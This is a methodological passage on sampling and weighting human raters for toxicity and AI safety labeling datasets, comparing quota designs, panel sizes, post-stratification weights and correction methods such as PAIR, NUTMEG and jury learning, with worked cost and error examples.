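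Projects therefore tend to fall back on quotas. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), for example, describes a survey of 500 Americans from an opt-in commercial panel. The researchers set loose targets for demographic groups and held back the groups that answer quickly, which gave slower groups time to reply.

Papers on data labeling sometimes call a pool "representative" or "stratified" when its members are volunteers recruited to fill quotas. Such a pool has the right number of people in each group, but without random selection, those people are more likely to differ systematically from the rest of their group.

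### Proportional or equal shares

Under *proportional allocation*, each group's share of the sample matches its share of the target population. A dataset maker who wants to learn more about what a small group thinks can instead *oversample* it, recruiting more of its members than its share would require.

The table compares the two for 100 raters who judge the same comment, when group A makes up 10% of the population. It gives approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, assuming random samples of raters and evenly divided opinion within each group.

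| Opinion being estimated | 10 from A, 90 others | 50 from A, 50 others |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | ±31 | ±14 |
| Everyone else | ±10 | ±14 |
| Whole population | ±10 | ±13 |

With only ten raters from A, the dataset maker learns almost nothing about A's opinion. Oversampling A more than halves the margin of error for that group but makes the estimate for the whole population slightly less precise. The ±13 margin for the whole population assumes that the dataset maker weights A's answers down to a tenth of the total, because counting every answer equally would give A five times its share of the vote.

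Fixing the number of raters in each stratum adds little precision to the overall estimate. With proportional allocation, sampling variance falls by the share of the variation that group membership explains, so if that share is 1%, the variance falls by 1%. Stratifying is more useful for making sure that a group is included at all.

In GRASP, Prabhakaran and colleagues propose a ratio that a dataset maker can use to decide which characteristics to stratify by. It divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 suggests that members share a view that outsiders don't. The highest ratio among the racial groups, for example, measures how much race matters for the labeling task. Calculating these ratios requires ratings from a varied pool, so they are most useful after a pilot.

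### Balancing the pool and balancing each panel

A pool that matches the census exactly can still produce lopsided panels. If A makes up 10% of a large pool and raters are assigned at random, a panel of *n* people has a 95% chance of including at least one member of A when

1 − 0.9ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The smallest panel that meets this condition has 29 people. For at least two members of A, the dataset maker must also subtract the chance of getting exactly one:

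1 − 0.9ⁿ − n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ 0.95

This takes 46 people. Under *stratified assignment*, the dataset maker gets two members of A by assigning two.

The table gives the cost for 1,000 items at 45 cents per judgment, excluding platform fees. *Whose View of Safety?* paid roughly that rate, $22.50 for about 50 items.

| Panel | Judgments | Pay | Items with fewer than two raters from A |
|---|---|---|---|
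| 29 at random | 29,000 | $13,050 | About 199 |
| 46 at random | 46,000 | $20,700 | About 48 |
| 2 from A and 18 others | 20,000 | $9,000 | 0 |
| 2 from A and 3 others | 5,000 | $2,250 | 0 |

The 20-person panel mirrors the population, so the dataset maker can count its votes without weighting them. On the five-person panel, A has 40% of the votes and needs only one more for a majority. The smaller panel is a cheap way to get A's votes on every item, but its unweighted majority is a poor estimate of the public's.

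Existing datasets balance their raters in different ways. POPQUORN matched its pool to the US population, while D3CODE had at least three people from every region label each comment.

Balancing the pool may be enough for some purposes. Eckman and colleagues point out that a model learns from patterns across many items, so the labels need to represent the population's views over the whole dataset more than on each item. Balancing the pool works for this if the dataset keeps individual votes. A model can then learn that, say, a fifth of people object to a certain kind of joke, whereas majority labels would hide most of those objections.

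### DICES: every rater judges every conversation

The 350 chatbot conversations that Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues used to test spam filters come from DICES, a dataset that avoids the panel problem by having every rater in the pool judge every conversation. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, planned for 120 American raters, ten in each of 12 combinations of three age groups and four racial groups. They recruited 123, who gave 350 × 123 = 43,050 sets of answers. Removing the 19 suspected spammers left 36,400.

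With this many answers per item, researchers can draw smaller panels from the data and see how the results change. According to AIhub's report on a talk by Lora Aroyo, the full pool was almost evenly split on about 20% of the conversations. With 20 to 50 raters, that share was between 23% and 35%, and with fewer than 20 it was around 40% or more. Some of the apparent ambiguity on small panels is therefore due to chance.

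The strata ended up unequal. The final pool included 13 multiracial raters, a group the original plan did not include. According to Prabhakaran and colleagues, it had 12 Asian millennials but only two white ones. Six of the 29 Black raters were removed, but none of the 22 Latine raters were. Chance could explain that difference, but dataset makers should still recruit some spare people in each stratum in case of such losses.

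The two papers also report different ages for the raters. Aroyo and colleagues count 27 people in the oldest group after the removals. Prabhakaran and colleagues list 42, more than the 31 in that group before anyone was removed. At least one count must be wrong, so it is unclear how far age could explain the white raters' unusual answers.

The DICES design is good for studying disagreement but expensive for labeling a large training set. At 45 cents per judgment, having 123 people judge each of 1,000 items would cost $55,350.

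### PRISM: matched samples without shared items

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific to talk with 21 language models and score their responses. For the United States and the United Kingdom, they used samples of 300 matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up, describes this matching as filling quotas. The samples were still somewhat skewed compared with recent census figures, and the researchers could only partly correct this. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate country studies to keep the countries with the most Prolific workers from dominating.

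Each PRISM participant wrote their own prompts, and nobody else scored the same conversation. The pool is carefully balanced, but no item has two raters who could agree or disagree, so there can be no majority labels. Jha tried to use PRISM to compare pools and had to give up for this reason. The closest thing to a shared item is a cluster of near-identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven nonreligious people asked.

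PRISM can still show how the choice of people affects the choice of a model. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of participants, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited others. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. The US sample as a whole tended to like the models picked by groups of 100 white Americans slightly more than those picked by groups of 100 people drawn from the full sample, so a dataset maker who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white groups. But nonwhite participants liked those groups' picks less.

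### DIVE: thirty strata across a thousand images

DIVE, the dataset introduced in *Whose View of Safety?*, combines a stratified pool with planned panels. The researchers wanted safety ratings for 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. They crossed two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups to make 30 strata, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each through Prolific. Within each stratum, they shuffled the images and gave each person about 50, so 20 people could cover the whole set once.

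After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, 637 raters remained. Each image had about 32 ratings, from between 20 and 30 of the strata. At $22.50 each, the recruits cost between $15,525 and $16,875, less than a random panel of 46 would have.

Most strata had only one rater per image, so the data can't show what young Black women, for example, thought of a particular image as a group. The broader groups are large enough to compare, with about six raters per image from each ethnic group.

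DIVE's rater pool is split equally among the five ethnic groups by design. In the dataset comparison in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), white people make up 69% of the PRISM participants counted but only 20% of DIVE's raters. An unweighted vote among DIVE's raters is therefore not an estimate of American opinion.

To simulate what a typical small project would have found, the researchers repeatedly drew five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. They then counted the images that the group's panel flagged and the other panel passed in at least half of the draws. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, 24 to 28 (about 6%) met this test for each of three groups: Black, Latine and South Asian raters.

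That number is modest, and part of it may be chance. Each image has only about six raters from a given ethnic group, so repeated draws of five use nearly the same people every time. Those draws can't show whether another six people from that group would have agreed.

### More raters per item when raters have habits

In their work on panel size, Homan and colleagues simulated ratings as if each came from a new person, so their simulation leaves out how strict each rater is. Adding other raters cancels out a strict rater's effect, but giving her more comments to rate doesn't.

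In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings to simulate comparisons between a good model and a worse one, in which they had randomly changed 30% of the answers. They then looked for the smallest number of judgments needed to reliably tell the two models apart.

When the score was mean absolute error, which compared the full spread of answers, modeling raters' behavior increased the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity ratings collected by Kumar and colleagues. On the toxicity ratings, it also increased the total number of judgments needed from 500 to 1,000.

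These figures are rough because, above ten raters, the researchers tested only multiples of 20, up to 100. The result also depends on the metric. When they measured accuracy against the most common answer in the toxicity data, one rater per comment remained the best choice, although the number of judgments needed rose from 500 to 2,500. The case for large panels is therefore strongest when a researcher cares about how opinions are distributed. Pandita and colleagues left demographic groups for later work.

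### Whose judgment should the labels represent?

Setting quotas requires a target population, and there is no agreement on which one to use. Eckman and colleagues ask whether it should be the people who use a model or the people it affects, and leave the question open.

When a system affects nearly everyone, the general public has the best claim to be represented among the raters. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) takes this view and borrows from sortition, the practice of choosing citizens by lottery. It draws a panel of 145 from existing raters to match the US population on seven characteristics, with every constrained category within 4.4 percentage points of its target. This gives the labels some democratic legitimacy, but small groups are outvoted most of the time, and many of the people voting may never have encountered the kind of abuse they are judging.

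A product's users are affected by its mistakes, and a company can reach them directly. Kirk and colleagues judge a model by how well it fits the preferences of its user population. This standard is weak for toxicity because abuse drives people away. If a forum's insults have made most women leave, its current users are a poor guide to how women would react to those insults.

The people a comment is about bear most of the harm and are more likely to recognize a reclaimed slur or a coded insult. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, argue that these people's labels should be the gold standard. They collected six ratings for each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Jews and women. Half of the ratings came from members of the group and half from outsiders. All raters judged whether the post would be toxic to that group, so the outsiders were partly guessing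 how its members would react.

Members and outsiders gave different labels to 27.5% of the posts, and outsiders were more often the ones who called a post toxic. Chance may account for much of the 27.5%. If three-quarters of people would give a post the same label, two panels of three would reach different majorities 26% of the time, even with no difference between the groups. That outsiders called more posts toxic is better evidence of a real difference, because chance alone would be equally likely to produce disagreements in either direction.

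A classifier trained on members' labels scored 75.2% on a test set of 669 posts that members had also labeled. One trained on outsiders' labels scored 72.3%, and one trained on a majority vote of both groups scored 74.9%. The members-only classifier beat the majority-vote one by about two posts, which is little evidence that excluding outsiders makes a better classifier. A platform might still prefer members' labels because members bear the harm.

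*Trained experts* are the natural choice for a company that wants to enforce a written policy. They can also notice dangers that other people miss. In 30% of the DICES conversations, the experts who write the guidelines chose "unsafe" while the crowd's majority chose "safe". The reverse happened in only 4%. Experts can also be fairly consistent. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports that, on average, 4.09 of the five policy-trained raters gave a DIVE image the same rating, even though DIVE's makers had favored images that these raters disagreed about. The average would be about 3.4 if each rater had tossed a coin.

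Although consistent, the policy-trained raters often passed images in the bias category that DIVE's wider pool found harmful. DIVE has no demographic data on these raters, so it can't show whether their training or their background was responsible. Experts also disagree more on open-ended tasks, as Jha's pairs did on half of their comparisons.

A dataset maker can draw raters from different populations for different types of comment. For example, experts could judge whether a post breaks the rule on threats, and members of the targeted group could judge whether a joke about them is demeaning. Choosing raters this way would narrow what Munir and colleagues call the "allocation gap," the mismatch between raters' identities and the context of what they judge.

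### Objections to recruiting by group

Cost is the most obvious objection. Maurer and colleagues support collecting many judgments per item but worry that this would shut out research teams with little money. They suggest studying existing datasets to find the kinds of items on which raters' backgrounds matter, then spending the budget on those. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) has a language model predict each group's ratings and collects human ratings where the predictions are worst. This method can waste money on groups whose members disagree a lot with each other, because the model's errors are also large for those groups.

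Recruiting by group also means asking people for sensitive information. Aroyo and colleagues got consent first and let raters choose "Prefer not to answer." Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes but acknowledge that privacy risks remain. Eckman and colleagues note that some crowdworkers give false answers to protect themselves. In a small stratum, even a few false answers can outnumber the true ones. If 1,000 applicants include ten real members of a group and 2% of the others falsely claim to belong to it, about two-thirds of the stratum will be outsiders. Keeping the answers confidential and not advertising which group a job needs would give applicants less reason to lie.

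Another objection is that members of a stratum aren't interchangeable. In DIVE, agreement among the youngest Black raters was 1.39 times their agreement with everyone else, but for the oldest Black raters the ratio was 1.06. Two raters also can't represent a group's range of opinion. If 70% of a group would flag a comment, two random members will both flag it 49% of the time and split 42% of the time. Assigning two people from a group ensures that every item gets labels from that group, but estimating the group's majority opinion takes more raters.

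Balanced panels can also overwork the few minority raters in an unbalanced pool. If a pool of 100 people includes ten from group A, and each of 1,000 items needs two raters from A and three others, each member of A would judge 200 items and everyone else about 33. The members of A might also be the ones reading insults about themselves, and only ten people would represent A's opinion across the whole dataset. If the pool instead had 40 raters from A and 60 others, everyone would judge 50 items. A dataset maker who wants balanced panels should therefore plan the panels first and recruit the pool to fit them.

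The hardest problem to fix is that volunteers may be untypical of their group. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who is more likely both to volunteer to label photos of possible violations and to see violations in them. Quotas for age and race wouldn't correct this, because annoyed cyclists could fill every stratum. In a 2025 talk, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman advises recruiting many diverse labelers and paying them adequately. Fair pay is worthwhile in itself, but Hitlin's experiment on Mechanical Turk gives little reason to expect it to attract very different people. A small second sample recruited another way, such as by mail, would at least show how far the volunteers' answers differ from those of people who hadn't sought the work.

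## Correcting an unbalanced pool after the labels are collected

A dataset maker who notices an imbalance only after the job is finished can't assign different panels, and if she used Mechanical Turk, she can't hire from the same pool again. She can still change how much each existing answer counts, or use the answers to estimate what absent raters would have chosen. Both methods require the individual votes, so they can't correct a dataset that contains only majority labels.

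### Making some answers count for more

The simplest correction is the *post-stratification weight*:

w = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample

Suppose group A makes up 30% of the target population but only 10 of 100 raters. Each answer from A gets a weight of 0.30/0.10 = 3, and each answer from anyone else gets 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78. If 80% of A and 30% of the others would label a comment offensive, the share of "offensive" votes is 35% without weighting and 45% with it, which matches the population.

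The weighted figure is also noisier, because ten people now supply 30% of the total. Survey researchers measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted answers that would give about the same precision:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 100² / (10 × 3² + 90 × 0.78²) ≈ 69

Weighting increases the margin of error on an evenly divided question from about ±10 to ±12 percentage points. Here the groups are 50 points apart, so the reduction in bias outweighs the loss of precision. When groups are closer, weighting can increase the total error. With these 100 raters and fairly even opinion in each group, weighting reduces the expected squared error only if the groups differ by more than about 17 points. With 1,000 raters in the same proportions, the threshold is about 5 points. Many demographic gaps in toxicity ratings are smaller than that.

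A person's weight also depends on who else is in the sample. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) describes seven polls that CBS ran with the same design in the week before the 1988 US presidential election. The weight of a man's answer relative to a woman's ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 across the polls because each sample had a different share of men. A dataset maker who removes suspected spammers therefore has to recalculate the remaining workers' weights.

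Weighting a group's votes treats its raters as if they were a random sample of that group. If a group's ten raters are more tolerant of insults than the group as a whole, tripling their votes gives that unusual tolerance more influence on the labels.

### Weights on a panel of five

Weights are much less useful for deciding the label of one comment. With five random raters per comment and a pool that is 10% A, the panels look like this:

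| Raters from A on the panel | Share of panels | A's share of the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 49% |
| 2 | 7% | 72% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 85% or more |

Most comments have no votes from group A, so there is nothing to weight. Where one member of A voted, her vote counts as 3 of the 6.1 weighted votes, and her label wins if just one other voter agrees with her. Her mistakes also count almost four times as much as anyone else's.

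If A's members all choose one label and everyone else chooses the other, weighting raises the share of comments that get A's label from 0.9% to about 8%. With random panels from a pool that was actually 30% A, the share would be about 16%.

Even a figure for the whole dataset can be wrong if the dataset maker calculates it panel by panel. For comments like the one above, averaging the panels' weighted results gives 41%, because the panels without A still count fully. She gets the correct 45% by adding up all the weighted votes before dividing.

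### PAIR: copying the labels of underrepresented raters

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply weights to training data by copying labels. PAIR has three steps:

1. Calculate each group's post-stratification weight.
2. Multiply all the weights by the same constant.
3. Round each weight to a whole number and include the label that many times.

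The constant matters because the weights are rounded. In the example above, weights of 3 and 0.78 would round to 3 and 1, which gives A only 25% of the labels. Multiplying both by 1.29 first gives 3.9 and 1, which round to 4 and 1, and A gets 31%.

The researchers tested PAIR on simulated raters. They started with 3,000 real tweets, took 12 judgments of each, and invented two equally common types of people. Strict raters were more likely than the real raters to call a tweet offensive, and lenient raters were less likely to, by a margin that ranged from 5 to 30 percentage points. The researchers then trained classifiers on four versions of the data:

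| Version | Lenient labels per tweet | Strict labels per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each included twice |

For offensive language, the two skewed versions produced poorly *calibrated* classifiers, meaning that their predicted probabilities didn't match the share of people who found tweets offensive. Calibration got worse as the difference between the two types grew. The PAIR version produced a classifier calibrated about as well as the balanced one. But the four classifiers hardly differed in F1, a score for yes-or-no answers, so the correction might do little for a filter that only gives such answers.

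The results for hate speech, which was rarer, were unstable. PAIR didn't help on the full set of tweets, but it seemed to help on 360 tweets where the original raters had split fairly evenly.

Some of the improvement in calibration follows automatically from doubling the strict labels. With six lenient labels and three strict ones, a 30-point margin lowers the average share of "offensive" votes by up to 10 points, and the doubling cancels this. It is less clear how well PAIR corrects the probabilities for single tweets. In one version of the paper, Eckman and colleagues measure calibration tweet by tweet. In another, they compare only the averages over all tweets, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Both versions describe the results in nearly the same words.

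The simulation was also an easy case. Every tweet had three strict raters, whereas real panels often have nobody from a small group. The two types of rater differed by the same margin on nearly every tweet, so the data had no equivalent of a coded insult that only one group recognizes. The researchers also knew each rater's type, and type alone caused the differences. They acknowledge that real groups are less uniform and that the characteristics that matter are hard to identify. If a dataset maker weights by age when raters actually differ by experience of abuse, copying thousands of labels could correct very little.

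Copying labels doesn't add information either. If six labels count once and three count twice, the effective sample size is 12²/(6 × 1² + 3 × 2²) = 8, which is less than the nine labels collected.

### Borrowing from similar comments

When a comment has at most one rater from group A, *multilevel regression with post-stratification* can help estimate the group's answer from its answers to similar comments. The dataset maker first fits a model that predicts how each group would answer, pulling estimates based on only a few answers toward what is typical. She then averages the groups' predicted answers, weighting each group by its share of the population.

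Suppose people score jokes about immigrants from 1 to 5, and across the dataset A's scores average one point higher than everyone else's. The others give a particular joke an average of 2, so the model initially expects A's average to be 3. It then moves toward the scores that A's members actually gave, by the fraction

n / (n + σ²/τ²)

where n is the number of raters from A, σ is the standard deviation of A's scores for the same joke, and τ measures how far A's true average tends to be from the expected one. If σ is 1 and τ is 0.5, one rater moves the estimate a fifth of the way and six raters move it three-fifths. The table gives the resulting population average if A is 30% of the population and each of its raters gives the joke a 5.

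| Raters from A | Weights alone | Multilevel regression with post-stratification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |

The model reduces the influence of one person's 5, and it uses group A's usual opinion to estimate a score for a joke that nobody from A saw. But it also makes unusual jokes look ordinary. If a joke contains an insult that only A's members understand, the model will underestimate their objection until several of them have scored it.

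Gelman developed these ideas for opinion surveys, where each person answers the same questions. He wrote in 2007 that researchers had not yet found a practical general solution. Dividing people by several characteristics at once can produce thousands of groups, many nearly empty. The choice of correction can also change the answer a lot. In a survey of New Yorkers, the estimated rise in the share of adults in good health between 1999 and 2001 was 3.4 percentage points using weighted averages and 6.6 points using a regression that controlled for the same characteristics.

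### NUTMEG: one true answer per group

Weighting assumes that every rater was careful. MACE and the Dawid–Skene method look for careless raters but mistake dissenters for them. NUTMEG, the method that Ivey and colleagues tested on simulated minorities, tries to avoid both problems by changing one assumption in MACE:

1. Each item has a separate true answer for each group, and all the answers are equally likely at the start.
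2. Each rater has a single reliability, the probability of answering in earnest on any given item.
3. A rater who answers in earnest gives the true answer of her own group.
4. A rater who doesn't, gives an answer according to a personal habit, such as always choosing "not offensive."
5. The program searches for the true answers, reliabilities and habits that best explain all the votes.

Ada, the careful rater who matched the consensus on only 80% of comments, would do well under NUTMEG because she agrees with other members of A. But a member of A who honestly disagrees with most of A would still look careless, because the method compares each rater with their own group instead of the whole pool.

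In the simulations, NUTMEG's reliability estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the share of careless answers rose from zero to 25%, NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's opinions fell by about 4%. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulated raters behaved much as NUTMEG assumes, with everyone who answered in earnest agreeing with the rest of their group.

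If nobody from group A rated an item, NUTMEG uses A's average answer on other items where the remaining groups answered as they did on this one. It doesn't use the items' text, so if A objects to a quarter of the comments that everyone else considers harmless, NUTMEG gives every such comment without a rater from A about a 25% chance of being offensive to A. The most likely answer for A is then "harmless" on all of them, including the ones A would object to.

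This helps explain why small minorities needed so many more raters per item in the simulations. When the minority is 10% of the pool, about 59% of items with five raters have no minority rater. The groups disagreed on 20% of items, so guessing that the minority agrees with the majority is wrong on a fifth of that 59%, or about 12% of all items. NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's opinions therefore can't exceed about 88%, however well it estimates the raters' reliability.

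Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real politeness and offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN. They trained classifiers on NUTMEG's labels, MACE's labels, majority labels or the raw votes, with a separate prediction for each demographic group. They then compared the predictions with the spread of answers from raters who had not supplied training labels. For politeness, the classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels came closest to that spread, but for offensiveness the choice of labels made no significant difference.

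Ivey and colleagues think the offensiveness ratings contain no systematic group differences. This is consistent with Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis, in which none of the demographic gaps in those ratings remained significant. The experiment also excluded groups that had supplied 5% or less of the ratings, so it provides no evidence about the groups most likely to be outvoted.

### Predicting the ratings of people who weren't asked

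A model that uses the comment's text can, in principle, distinguish an insult aimed at group A from a harmless remark even if nobody from A rated either one. *When the Majority is Wrong* presents a system that combines two models. One identifies the group that a comment might harm. The other predicts the score from 0 to 4 that a particular rater would give the comment, based on its text and a description of the rater, such as a 55- to 64-year-old white woman who is a parent and politically independent. Together they estimate how members of the targeted group would rate the comment.

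On Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset, a model given only the text was off by 0.76 points when predicting the targeted group's average rating. Adding descriptions of the raters' demographics and online experiences reduced the error to 0.59. The average error was 0.37 points for conservatives and 1.24 for liberals. The part of the system that identifies the targeted group matched a human reader's list exactly on 58 of 100 comments and at least partly on 81.

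These gains may not carry over to people outside the pool. More than 91% of the distinct descriptions fitted only one rater, and most raters probably had other answers in the training data, so the model may have partly learned to recognize individuals. In other datasets, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues also found that demographics helped mainly when they singled out one person. However, adding ID numbers made the predictions worse, perhaps because a language model handles words better than arbitrary numbers.

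In *jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the user chooses whose opinions should count. The system learns to predict each rater's answers from past ratings and demographics. The user then sets the make-up of a jury, for example by giving half the seats to women, and gets the jurors' predicted votes and a verdict. This makes the choice of target population visible, and anyone who disagrees with it can pick another jury. But as *When the Majority is Wrong* points out, users may not realize whom a comment targets, or may pick jurors likely to agree with them.

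Jury learning relies heavily on raters' past answers. On Kumar and colleagues' data, its average error was 0.81 points with demographics alone and 0.61 when it was also given the rater's identity. If a group has no raters in the pool, the model has no past answers from that group to learn from. Giving a group more seats on the jury doesn't add people to the pool, so if the pool contains three members of group A, six jurors from A can represent the views of at most three people.

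A newer system, described in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026), learns from broad group membership alone. It combines one component for the rater's group with another for the group that a post targets. After training, the user decides how much weight each rater group gets for posts about each target, which the researchers call a normative choice. The researchers gave all the weight to the targeted group, and the system had an average F1 of 0.65 on a hate speech dataset, compared with 0.55 for a simpler model based on the one in *When the Majority is Wrong*. When software identified each post's target, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.49.

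Even with known targets, the new system caught only 53% of toxic posts for the Asian group, compared with 70% for the Black group. Gupta and colleagues left out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander groups because the dataset had too few ratings from them, so their system, like NUTMEG, was not tested on the groups that most need a correction.

### Grouping raters by how they vote

Many datasets contain individual votes but no demographics. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group raters by behavior instead. They measure how well each pair of raters agrees on the items both judged, then use a standard clustering method to group raters who tend to agree. They give each item a separate label from each cluster and train a classifier to predict all of these labels.

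On 13 hate speech datasets, mostly in African languages, the best version of the method had an average F1 of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels. These scores do not measure whether the method recovers minority opinions, because the researchers combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and scored the result against the original majority labels. Even a classifier that captured a small cluster's objections perfectly would not raise the score by doing so.

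Some of the baselines were also very weak. On sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, the classifier trained on majority labels scored 23.5, about what it would get by labeling every item negative. The clusters' score of 71.8 looks like a large gain partly because this baseline seems to have learned nothing. In many of the 40 datasets, the same few people had rated every item, so each rater became a cluster.

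Clusters could still help a dataset maker notice that her raters fall into camps, but she can't use them to rebalance the pool because no census counts such camps.

### Adding a few human ratings to a language model's

A language model can rate every comment cheaply, but its ratings may poorly match those of some groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* uses a small number of human ratings to measure and correct the model's error for each group. The researchers tested this on 1,000 offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN, using 200 of them to estimate each age group's average. The table gives the typical error of these estimates in percentage points.

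| Method | Raters aged 50 or over | Average of three age groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 told to answer as a given type of person | 28.4 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 plus 200 human ratings chosen at random | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2 plus 200 human ratings aimed at poorly predicted groups | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from having human ratings. Collecting more of them from groups the model predicted poorly slightly improved the estimates for the oldest raters but made estimates worse on average. Prompting the model to answer as an older person could not replace ratings from older people. The method estimates a group's average rating over a whole dataset, so it doesn't provide a label for any particular comment.

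### Dissenters are the hardest to predict

All these predictions are most valuable for people who see a comment differently from everyone else. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) used 15 algorithms and 46 datasets to test whether such people are harder to predict. They gave each rater a disagreement score, based on how often other raters of the same text had chosen a different answer, and compared this score with the algorithms' errors in predicting answers from that rater that they had not seen.

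Predictions were less accurate for raters who disagreed more. With each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of its maximum (95% interval 1.6% to 3.3%), or about 0.4 on a five-point scale. The pattern remained when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms. Predictions were not significantly more accurate for raters who had supplied more answers.

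This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace absent minority raters with predictions, though the evidence is indirect. The algorithms used rating behavior but no demographics, so the study didn't test jury learning or the system that predicts a targeted group's ratings. The raters with high disagreement scores also include both careful dissenters like Ada and people who click at random, whose ratings nobody can predict. A study that separated the two groups might find a smaller loss of accuracy for the careful dissenters.

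Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset makers who want accurate models should write guidelines that increase agreement among raters. That is sensible when raters are applying a policy. But if the labels are supposed to record people's own opinions, such guidelines could make the model look better by removing the opinions it failed to predict.

### When to hire new raters

If the underrepresented group still has dozens of raters and the dataset maker knows which raters belong to it, she can often estimate a figure for the whole dataset without collecting more votes. Weighting the existing votes should remove much of the error caused by the pool's make-up. If several members of the group voted on each comment, she can also work out the group's own label for each one.

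A researcher needs new raters if the pool contains only one or two members of a group, because no calculation can work out the opinions of thousands of people from theirs. She also needs new raters if the members in the pool are not typical of the group.

When nobody from a group happened to rate some of the comments, a model's predictions are a useful guide to which ones to buy the group's ratings for. *When the Majority is Wrong* recommends using its system this way, to find comments that need more ratings from a particular community. Suppose group A makes up 10% of the pool and each of 1,000 comments has five random raters. About 590 comments will have no rater from A, and getting two for each would cost $531 at 45 cents per judgment. If a model picks out the 100 comments on which A seems most likely to disagree, two ratings of each cost $90. Since models predict dissenters badly, the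 researcher should spend another $90 on two ratings each for a random 100 of the remaining 490, to estimate how many objections the model missed.
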